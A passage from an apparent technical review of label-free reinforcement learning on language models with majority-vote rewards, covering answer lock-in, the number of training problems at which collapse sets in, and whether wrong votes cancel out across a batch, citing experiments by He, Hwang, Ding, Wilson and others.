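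This may help explain the losses in Lin and colleagues' runs. Sampling noise alone should rarely overturn an answer that starts with half of the responses and a clear lead, yet the Llama model lost 269 such answers on MATH500. He and colleagues' single-problem runs lost the correct answer on only one of 25 problems, though the comparison is loose because the models and rewards differ. Lin and colleagues also used a mini-batch size of 1, which led to the fastest collapse in He and colleagues' sweep, so aggressive updating may have contributed too.

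### Forecasting the winner before training

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three real models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, they chose 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. The model answered with a letter, without writing any reasoning first. They left out questions on which one letter already had 95% of the probability, and included at least 50 on which the most probable letter was wrong and the second most probable was correct.

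The researchers trained the model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In the main runs, they trained it on one question until a letter reached 95%. Before any training, they measured how updates on each letter would change the other letters' scores. They then simulated each run 2,000 times, holding those effects fixed, and recorded how often each letter won.

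They judged the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. These are the scores for forecasting whether the initial leader wins, on runs with an uncertain outcome in which the two leaders were expected to stay ahead of the rest:

| Model | Simulation with shared weights | Formula for separate scores |
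|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.116 | 0.172 |

For the two smaller models, the formula that ignores shared weights did about as badly as always forecasting 50%. A version corrected for them came within about 0.002 of the simulation. The simulation also beat a statistical model that used the starting probabilities, even though that model was fitted to the actual outcomes. This is good evidence that which answer wins depends heavily on conditions researchers can measure before training.

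The forecast percentages are less reliable than the ranking of questions by risk. On new training settings, the forecasts were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the 7-billion-parameter model. When three or more answer letters were close and the measurements suggested that a third could overtake the top two, a third letter won in 31% to 61% of runs. The two-answer formula can't describe those cases, but the simulation predicted them fairly well.

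The questions with a wrong leader and a correct runner-up show how often chance and shared weights rescue the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, there were 113 such questions:

| Samples per vote | Correct runner-up wins | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| 16 | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 32 | 11.8% | 11.1% |

Larger votes made rescue less likely, which fits He and colleagues' explanation for why larger groups collapsed sooner.

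### How permanent lock-in is

Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided once one answer letter has 95% of the probability. To see whether decisions last, they trained on 14 sets of 64 questions for 300 steps with each of two optimizers, continuing after the questions were decided. No other letter later overtook the leading one in any of the 1,792 cases.

This is unsurprising given the arithmetic of voting. If an answer has 95% of the probability, about two thirds of all groups of eight sampled answers are unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no update on that question. Even if a single rival has all of the remaining 5%, it wins the vote in only about one group in 5,000. One such win would barely reduce the leading answer's advantage, and almost every time the rival appears without winning, training lowers its probability further.

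The result covers at most a few hundred steps on the same small sets of questions, so it doesn't show that a settled answer would last through a long run in which thousands of other problems keep changing the shared weights. In Shafayat and colleagues' longest run, the model ended up giving every question the same answer, so even well-established answers can change when the whole model shifts. A wrong answer may therefore be permanent only in the sense that further votes on the same question are very unlikely to remove it. A wrong answer to one question also doesn't necessarily harm the model's answers to others.

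The law also covers a much simpler setting than ordinary mathematical reasoning. Hwang and colleagues derive it for single-token answers from a fixed list, which in their experiments is ten letters. With free-form answers, new ones can appear during training, and each answer's probability depends on many possible lines of reasoning. Their training also omits clipping, the KL penalty and any exploration bonus. The weights become more responsive as training progresses, so questions lock in sooner than in the simulations. The Llama model took about half the predicted number of steps.

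The forecasts may also not carry over to training in lower precision, even on the same multiple-choice questions. Hwang and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in a common 16-bit format changed the scores by more than a typical update did. At the usual step size, the error in a single update was about 0.5% with 32 bits and 660% with 16 bits.

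## Why collapse depends on the number of training problems

A model can train on its own votes for a long time without collapsing if it has few enough problems to train on. The earlier comparison of four training sets could not show this clearly, because the runs on larger sets also took more steps. He and colleagues then ran a better-controlled experiment in which every run lasted 600 steps and only the number of problems changed.

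### Six training sets, 600 steps each

They drew random subsets of DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each with the majority-vote reward. Each step used 32 problems, so every run worked through 19,200 problems, counting repeats. The size of the set determined how often the model came back to the same one:

| Problems in the set | Passes through the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
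| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The researchers ran each of the three smallest training set sizes with three random seeds. Runs on 32 problems never collapsed, and runs on 512 always did. With 32 problems, the model soon agreed with itself almost completely, but its gold-label reward stayed high.

The run that repeated its problems most was therefore among the least likely to collapse. With the largest set, the model trained on a typical problem only once. One vote can't make the model settle on an answer, so its loss of accuracy on any given problem must have come mainly from updates on other problems. Theory that treats each problem separately can't explain this.

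He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems causes local overfitting. On this account, a model trained on 32 problems learns isolated facts about them and otherwise behaves as before, while a large set forces changes throughout the network that shift the whole policy. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512.

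Those measurements are weak support. A factor of two is small compared with the difference between a working model and a collapsed one. He and colleagues also measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, but testing whether the change was local requires problems the model had not trained on.

The figure of 0.057 is probably an average per token, although the researchers' formula describes whole responses. Raising an answer's probability from $p$ to nearly 1 requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ per response. If 0.057 were the divergence per response, the majority answers would already have had about 94% of the probability at the start. In the researchers' runs on single MATH500 problems, the leading answers started far lower.

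### Test-time training and training at scale

Test-time training means training a model, without labels, on the questions it has to answer. The question sets are usually small, which may be why the method looks stable. He et al. compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on all of DAPO, using 40 problems per step in both cases. On AMC, the self-reward and the gold-label reward both rose and then levelled off. On DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

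The AMC run also improved the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. That doesn't fit a strict version of local overfitting, since something the model learned from 40 problems carried over to others.

Earlier test-time results are weaker evidence of how the number of training problems affects collapse, because the runs were also short. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over AIME 2024 and 10 over MATH500, or 2,400 and 5,000 problems counting repeats, far fewer than the 19,200 in the fixed-step experiment.

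Training on the test questions is not safe in itself. The accuracy of Lin and colleagues' Llama model fell sharply when they trained it on MATH500. That set has 500 problems, about as many as the smallest subset on which He and colleagues saw collapse, though the two studies used different models and training settings.

Training on more than a few hundred problems doesn't always cause collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw none when they trained on the roughly 5,800 easiest problems in DAPO. The number of problems a model can train on without collapsing seems to depend on how settled its answers are at the start.

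They also suspected that small sets are stable because their votes soon stop changing. Ding uses a similar idea to calculate how many problems are too many.

### A parameter that every problem shares

Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$, also called its logit. It has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The first part, $u_i$, is specific to problem $i$. The second comes from a parameter $v$ that all the problems share, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly $v$ affects each problem. In a language model, $v$ could represent anything that moves many answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number or for short answers.

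Each training step uses a batch of $B$ problems and averages their updates. A given problem is in the batch with probability $B/N$, and its contribution is divided by $B$, so on average $u_i$ moves at $1/N$ of the speed it would have if the model trained on that problem alone. The shared parameter receives updates from every problem in every batch, so adding problems doesn't slow it down. The average change is

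$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\text{mean}_j\,F(z_j)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $F$ is the single-problem drift towards the current majority answer. The coupling appears squared because it acts twice, first when a problem's update changes $v$ and again when $v$ changes the other problems. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two terms have equal weight at 100 problems. Beyond that, the shared term has the larger weight.

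If half the problems favour the first answer and half favour the second equally strongly, their effects on $v$ cancel. Each problem then becomes more certain of its own answer, as the single-problem theory predicts. But sampling noise soon disturbs the balance, and the outcome then depends on how certain the model already is.

Suppose the model assigns 60% probability to its favoured answer on every problem, and a chance shift raises the probability of the first answer by about two percentage points throughout. Where the model favours the first answer, that answer now has 62% probability and the drift towards it is 0.057. Where it favours the second, that answer now has 58% and the drift towards it is 0.039. The net drift is towards the first answer, so the shift grows.

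At 90%, the same shift has the opposite effect. The two groups move to 92% and 88%, with drifts of 0.062 towards the first answer and 0.080 towards the second, so the net push opposes the shift. The drift is strongest at about 79%, or a logit of 1.317, and weakens on either side. The problems together amplify a common push below that point and damp it above.

### The critical number of problems

The danger is temporary, because each problem's own votes eventually carry it past 79%. The outcome depends on how much the common shift has grown by then. Let $a$ be the size of each problem's logit, and let $w$ be the common shift. While $a$ is below 1.317,

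$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$$

where $F'$ is the slope of the drift. More problems slow the first process but not the second, so the shift has longer to grow. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and the step size. Integrating from the initial $a$ up to 1.317 then gives the total growth of $\ln w$, which Ding calls the amplification:

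$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

Here $F^*$ is the maximum drift, 0.096. If noise creates an initial shift of size $\delta$, the shift grows to about $\delta e^{\Lambda}$. Collapse requires this to be large enough to overturn the problems that favour the other answer, which happens when it is of order 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

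with $a$ now meaning the initial logit. In simulations, collapse set in at an amplification of about 2.6, meaning that the shift had grown about 13-fold. That value can replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula.

Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial logit of 0.5, which means 62% for the favoured answer. The drift there is 0.0576, so the logarithm is 0.514 and

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{0.01 \times 0.514} \approx 500$$

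At an initial logit of 1.0, or 73% confidence, the drift is 0.0909, close to its maximum. The logarithm falls to 0.057, and the critical number of problems rises to about 4,500, nine times the number at 62% confidence.

The first number is close to the range where He and colleagues saw the change from stable to unstable, but this is not evidence for the theory, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a language model. The value of 0.1 is just what Ding used in many of the simulations, and doubling it would divide both critical numbers by four.

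### What the simulations confirm

Ding tested the formula by simulating the same model with real sampling, voting and small batches. Each problem had three samples per vote, and the initial majority was correct on 80% of problems. In runs that collapsed, the self-reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical sizes followed the starting confidence roughly as predicted:

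| Initial logit | Favoured answer | Predicted critical number | Simulated critical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 160 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 510 | 536 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 10,000 | 8,740 |
| 1.4 and above | 80% and above | None | No collapse |

The result in the last row held even at 16,384 problems, and at smaller sizes in runs ten times the usual length. No problem's answer changed in any of those runs. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings could end differently. At 584 problems, some collapsed and others did not, depending on noise in the first 100 or so passes.

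Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 cut the critical number from 5,750 to 60, about a 96-fold drop, compared with the 64-fold drop the inverse-square law predicts. Batch size mattered much less. Increasing it 16-fold roughly doubled the critical number, because larger batches reduce the initial noise and the critical number depends only logarithmically on that noise.

Even if a model is confident on most problems, a minority of undecided ones can be enough to cause collapse when the training set is large. When 30% of the problems started at a logit of 0.3 and the rest at 2.0, the population collapsed at about 14,700 problems.

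The choice of optimizer has a larger effect. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, the inverse-square law still held, but the critical number was about nine times as high. Extending that result to $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial logit of 0.5 gives about 3,500 problems instead of 500. Shafayat and colleagues used a variant of Adam, so 500 would be a poor estimate for runs like theirs even if the coupling were right.

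The formula describes Ding's own model well in these simulations, but they can't show that language models collapse for the same reason. The theory does account for the most puzzling result in the experiment by He and colleagues, the collapse on 16,384 problems after barely one pass. If the set is far larger than the critical size, problems stay undecided throughout, and the shared push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. Collapse should then take about the same number of steps however large the set is.

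The theory also fits the observation that models that start out less certain fail sooner. In He and colleagues' runs on all of DAPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B had reward accuracy near zero by step 200, while a related model with lower initial entropy, fine-tuned on reasoning examples, stayed above 0.8. But fine-tuning can raise accuracy as well as confidence, so the comparison doesn't show that confidence caused the difference.

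In Ding's simulations with GRPO, increasing the group size from three to 16 samples per vote raised the critical number of training problems from 548 to 1,557, which makes larger groups safer. But He et al. found that larger groups collapsed sooner. Both can be true, because a larger vote also makes the drift steeper around an even split. A training set far above the critical number would then collapse in fewer steps, even though that number is higher.

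A bigger gap is that He and colleagues don't report whether their models gave the same answer to every question in the dataset-size experiment. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model gave one answer to every question, as Ding's theory describes. If the models trained on 512 problems instead settled on wrong answers that varied between questions, explaining those answers with Ding's theory would require a different shared direction.

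### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding also tested the mechanism in a real network, a two-layer Transformer with a simple task. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. The network trained briefly with labels, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy, and then continued training on majority votes alone. Ding did 924 of these label-free runs, on sets of 16 to 2,048 problems.

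An ordinary version of the network also collapsed more often when trained on more problems. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the same network less certain, led to more collapses too.

A modified version processed each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. Any change that moved all outputs equally cancelled out, so this network had almost no shared direction. Ding then restored one in controlled amounts by adding a trainable constant to the output. The strength below compares the effect of a training step through this constant with the step's effect on the problem that produced it:

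| Strength of the restored direction | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 or 3 | 335 of 336 |

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than the other two rows, because this network's design makes collapse difficult. Swapping the halves of an input always reverses the network's answer, so it can't give every possible input the same answer. It could still have given the same answer to all its training problems, which is how Ding measured collapse. In the other two rows, where a shared direction was available, training on votes almost always made the network collapse along it, even though the network had started out mostly correct.

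Networks also have a kind of coupling between problems that protects against collapse. Training that makes the network more certain of its answer to one problem can also make it more certain of its different answers to other problems, so every problem leaves the undecided range faster. In theory and in the simulations, enough of this coupling prevents collapse no matter how many problems there are, so a larger set is not always more dangerous.

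### Poor forecasts and a second route to collapse

To be useful in practice, the theory would have to predict collapse from measurements on the starting model. Ding measured the initial confidence and both kinds of coupling in each small Transformer, then used these measurements to simulate what should happen. The simulations ranked the runs well by risk of collapse but badly underestimated that risk. They gave an average collapse chance of 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed.

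Ding also compared forecasts and outcomes for each combination of settings and set size, counting a forecast as right if it put the chance of collapse above 50% when collapse occurred or below 50% when it didn't. The simulations' forecasts were right in 71% of cases, slightly less often than predicting collapse every time, which would have been right in 73%.

Almost all the simulation's errors were of the dangerous kind, where it forecast stability but most runs collapsed. This happened in 43 cases, and the reverse happened in only one. One network started with nearly all its answers outside the undecided range, so the theory predicted that a shared shift would hardly grow, but the network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

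The modified networks collapsed more often than predicted partly because the couplings change during training. In one of them, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within a single pass, while the shared coupling only halved. The couplings in the ordinary networks changed much less, so this doesn't explain why those networks also collapsed more often than predicted. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, where there are many more ways for problems to affect one another.

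A second failure came from trying to suppress the shared direction. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch, which opposes any push towards a single answer but still lets the model become certain about individual problems. In the simulations, a bonus with a weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse and kept accuracy at 78%.

In the Transformer, the same bonus reduced the number of collapsed runs from seven of eight to none of 24, but accuracy still fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The bonus blocked the first direction, but the network had others that shifted its answers to many problems at once while keeping the totals balanced. It moved along one of these instead and became confident in an arbitrary rule that sorted inputs into two equal groups, a failure that a check for repeated answers would not have detected. Ding compared the rule with simple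 input features, and none matched it more than 58% of the time.

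## When wrong votes cancel out and when shared errors do not

Majority-vote training can turn a wrong majority answer into a correct one, although theory that treats each problem separately implies that it can't. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 without labels, its majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) on those questions rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, a net gain of 94 of the 500 problems. If training had only made each problem's existing majority answer more likely, maj@64 would have stayed at 66.4% and pass@1 could not have exceeded that figure, but pass@1 reached 83.4%.

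Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes can cancel out because training combines many problems into one update. Wrong labels on different problems push the model's weights in unrelated directions, so most of those pushes offset each other. If the errors have something in common, the pushes add up instead.

### Gains from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues offered a partial explanation. A wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward, zero, to every wrong answer that differs from it. They call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the starting model's majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet reward accuracy was 92% because the model's answers were scattered. The most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of all responses.

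But training still positively reinforces only the wrong rollouts that won the vote. Lucky hits can explain why a wrong vote does limited damage, but not why the correct answer should later win. The correct answer can win only if something carries over from other problems.

He and colleagues saw such a carry-over even when nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six MATH500 problems, with sequence log-probability as the reward. For each problem, the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. Still, the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to correct.

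Those two problems were a favourable choice, because they were the two on which the model had also corrected its answer when it trained on them directly. The model probably learned to commit in general to its most likely response, which helps wherever that response is correct. Errors can't have cancelled out here, because each run trained on a single problem.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 DAPO problems for which the most common answer among 64 responses was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Each vote during training used eight responses. One or two of the 32 majority answers were correct at a few early steps, but none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

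He et al. suggest that small sets are safe because overfitting is local. That could explain why this training did no harm, but it doesn't explain a gain. The model may have learned something that doesn't depend on the answer being right, such as finishing its response and putting the answer in the required box. A control run that rewarded only correct format, like the one Prabhudesai and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain came from this.

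### How one problem moves with the batch

For each problem in a batch, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that rewarded rollouts become more likely and the others less likely. It then adds these gradients together and changes the weights once. Wilson and colleagues measured how much a problem's own gradient contributes to the change in the model's output on that problem.

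A problem's own gradient contributes far less to the change in the model's output on that problem than the rest of the batch does. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on it less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change on the two Qwen3 models. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.83% in a batch of 64. Hwang and colleagues found a larger share, 8%, but they measured only the change in the gap between the two leading letters.

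A wrong label therefore does little to determine how training changes the model's answers to that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The other problems in the batch contributed almost exactly as much to this improvement as they would have with gold labels.

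### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that gold labels would produce from a batch, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority votes on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold-label update that is lost when training on votes. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is a movement at right angles to the gold-label update. Steady shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and optimizers such as Adam largely compensate for it. Misdirection moves the weights in a direction that training on gold labels would not.

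On average, random label errors only shrink the update. Suppose a program flips each gold reward with probability $\varepsilon$. A correct rollout receives $1-\varepsilon$ on average and an incorrect one receives $\varepsilon$, so the difference between them falls from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. Only this difference matters once the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 40% of its original length and points in the same direction. The flips also add noise, but the noise on one problem is unrelated to the noise on the next.

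The sum of vectors in unrelated directions grows slowly as more are added, so even a weak shared direction eventually dominates. The sum of 100 vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions has a length of about 10. If the average cosine between two of them is 0.02 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), the length is about 17. With 10,000 vectors, the length is about 100 if the directions are unrelated and about 1,400 if the average cosine is 0.02.

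Wilson and colleagues apply this to the label errors. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the share of problems with a wrong majority answer in a batch of $B$. Let $\rho_g$ be the average cosine between the gold-label gradients of two problems, let $\rho_e$ be the average cosine between the misdirected parts of two errors, and let $s_e/s_g$ be the typical size of such an error relative to a gold-label gradient. The length of the misdirection relative to the gold-label update, $R$, then satisfies

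$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

For example, suppose half the majority answers are wrong, errors are as large as gold-label gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. The misdirection $R$ is then:

| Problems per batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Weakly related ($\rho_e = 0.005$) | As related as the gold gradients ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|---|
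| 32 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If errors are unrelated, a large enough batch removes the misdirection, however many labels are wrong, but shared errors keep it above a minimum at any batch size. A misdirection of 0.5 turns the update by only about 27 degrees, so a single step would still mostly help, but the deviation is dangerous because it recurs at every step. Shared errors can also point directly against the gold-label update, which increases $\beta$, and once $\beta$ exceeds 1, the model moves away from the gold labels' direction.

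### Measurements on five models

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every response. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

Even two gold-label updates differ if they come from different problems, so a cosine below 1 doesn't by itself count against majority voting. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and compared updates across them. Let $X$ be the cosine between a majority-vote update and a gold-label one, $Y$ the cosine between two gold-label updates, and $Z$ the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates what the cosine between majority-vote and gold-label updates would be without the noise from sampling problems:

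| Model | Gold and gold ($Y$) | Vote and gold ($X$) | Estimate without noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

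Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. The match is very close for the smallest Qwen model. The intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to allow a true angle of about 20 degrees.

The errors looked unrelated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gold-label gradients of two problems was 0.022 where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average between two label errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. The common direction in the gold-label gradients starts to dominate once a batch has about 40 to 50 problems, and these training batches had 256, well above that.

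Some of the agreement may come from learning to give an answer at all. At the first training step, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had no answer that the program could extract, and both rewards give such responses zero. This lesson is the same for every problem, whichever answer the vote picks. Learning to answer probably matters less for the instruction-tuned Llama models, where the estimate is also close to 1 but less precise.

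The comparison also leaves out problems on which the rollouts were all correct or all wrong, because gold labels produce no update there. Majority voting can still produce an update when the rollouts are all wrong but give different answers. When Wilson and colleagues included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. A training set of mostly problems beyond the model's ability would therefore need larger batches, even if the errors were unrelated.

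### The same number of errors in a different pattern

Wilson and colleagues then changed the pattern of errors while keeping their number about the same. In one version, they flipped gold rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so that every problem had the same kind of error. They also tested several other rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

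| Reward | Responses scored differently from gold | Estimated cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold with random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Gold with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold with random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
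| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |

The algebra guarantees the result for random flips, so those rows mainly confirm that the estimate works. The value at 30.8% has no confidence interval because the update was too noisy. The length rule is more informative. It turned the update most of the way to a right angle from the gold direction when a fifth of the rewards were wrong, and slightly past a right angle when just under a third were wrong.

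Confidence rewards and the learned reward model, a separate model trained to score responses, fall short because they favour the same kind of response on every problem. An estimate of 0.97 to 0.98 means a deviation of only 11 to 14 degrees, but results were worse on other models. For self-certainty, the estimate was 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B before adjusting for length and 0.96 after. On the two Llama models it was 0.76 and 0.79 even after the adjustment. This is another reason self-certainty training failed on models that majority voting had improved.

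How closely the errors align doesn't fully predict the ranking. The reward model's errors had the highest average cosine of any reward tested, 0.054, yet its update stayed close to the gold direction. The errors of the vote weighted by self-certainty were barely more aligned than chance, but its update deviated slightly more than the reward model's. The size and number of errors also matter, as the formula for $R$ implies, and majority voting made the fewest errors of any reward in the table whose errors Wilson and colleagues could count.

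### Gold labels still finish ahead

Even when majority votes update a model in the right direction, training on them may not produce the same result as training on gold labels. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels, and tested it on MATH500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems.

Majority-vote training corrected some wrong majorities on unseen problems. Of the 134 hardest MATH500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of these (20%) had a correct one, while only three of the other 68 went from correct to wrong. Some majorities also change by chance, since two samples from the same model can disagree. When the researchers compared two such samples, four of the 55 majorities that were wrong in the first (7%) were correct in the second.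 The numbers are small, but they support the idea that training on other problems can correct a model's answer.

Training on majority votes raised maj@64 on all of MATH500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on gold labels raised it to 84.5%. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. Majority votes thus produced about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. The 2.5-point rise in maj@64 is far smaller than the 18.8 points in Zuo and colleagues' run, which used a different model and trained on the test questions.

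Sharpening on individual problems probably explains part of the gap between the two runs. In the majority-vote run, the self-reward exceeded accuracy on the training problems by 9 points at first and by 15 points later, while in the gold-label run the difference stayed at 9 to 10 points. Wrong majorities were growing, even though they barely affected the direction of each update. Lin and colleagues consider the vote a reliable reward only while the correct answer holds a majority. That condition is too strict for the batch as a whole, but it still matters for lock-in on a single problem.

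Small errors may also build up over time. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between errors from nine consecutive steps and found an average of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold-label gradients. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated, but more slowly than the sum of the gold-label gradients. A small error shared across steps could matter more later in training if the shared-direction instability amplifies it.

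Wilson and colleagues' results help explain why majority-vote training works at first, but their runs were too short to show whether errors keep cancelling until collapse. The runs lasted 26 steps of 256 problems each, or about 6,700 problems, whereas He and colleagues' default run collapsed after about 18,000. In the majority-vote run, entropy rose sharply after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that phase.

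At step 20, the researchers also tested labels from the untrained model's votes. These were nearly as accurate as fresh labels (33% of majority answers were correct, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold-label update, compared with 98%. Shafayat and colleagues had found that training on stored votes was more stable than repeated voting and about as accurate. The two findings are compatible because the stored labels shrank the update much more than fresh labels did, which mainly slows learning, but misdirected it only slightly more.

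### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Whether errors cancel depends on why the answers are wrong. Suppose a model forgets to convert annual interest rates to monthly ones. Its majority answers to 100 loan questions may be 100 different wrong numbers, but each vote rewards the same omission, so the errors add up. If the model instead misreads a different figure in each question, the wrong answers look just as varied, but the errors mostly cancel. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing errors across questions. Most available measurements cover agreement on one question at a time, so they show how often confident mistakes occur but not whether those mistakes share a cause.

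In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) of the investment company Vanguard measured this agreement on financial questions. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They varied the questions in up to ten ways, such as rephrasing them, translating them or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind, and scored the consistency of each model's answers from 0 to 1.

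Of 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of these, or nearly half of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The share of errors that were consistent ranged from 48% on the easier of two sets of professional exam questions to 83% on a set that required calculations from financial tables.

Consistent answers were still more reliable, with an error rate of 5.8% compared with 34% for inconsistent ones. Most errors were consistent because 90% of all answers were. These errors are the hardest for majority voting to detect, since asking again usually gives the same result.

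The two models also tended to fail on the same items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of 4,264 items, but they were both wrong on 282. Shared misconceptions could cause this, and so could questions that are hard for both models. The items include several variations of the same question, so the 282 cases come from a smaller number of distinct questions.

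In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked why samples agree when the majority answer is wrong. They reanalysed public data in which GPT-4.1 family models had answered each question 50 times per run. The majority answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs on GPQA, depending on the model and prompt, and in 56% to 83% of runs on AIME problems.

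One explanation for the agreement is that each question has a particular wrong answer that the model tends to give. To test this, the researchers used the model's other runs on a question to estimate how likely it was to give each answer, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. The simulated votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models tested under one fixed procedure, they reproduced almost all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

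The unexplained part for GPT-4.1 may come from how the data were collected, because 53 people each wrote their own prompts. The simulation also can't show whether a preference comes from a mistake specific to one question or a misconception that affects hundreds of questions.

With a single average preference for all AIME questions, the simulation reproduced only about a quarter as much agreement for GPT-4.1 as it did with a separate preference for each question. So a general preference for certain answers can't account for most of the agreement. But a repeated reasoning mistake, like the one in the loan example, could still produce a different wrong answer to each question.

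### Training on shared misconceptions

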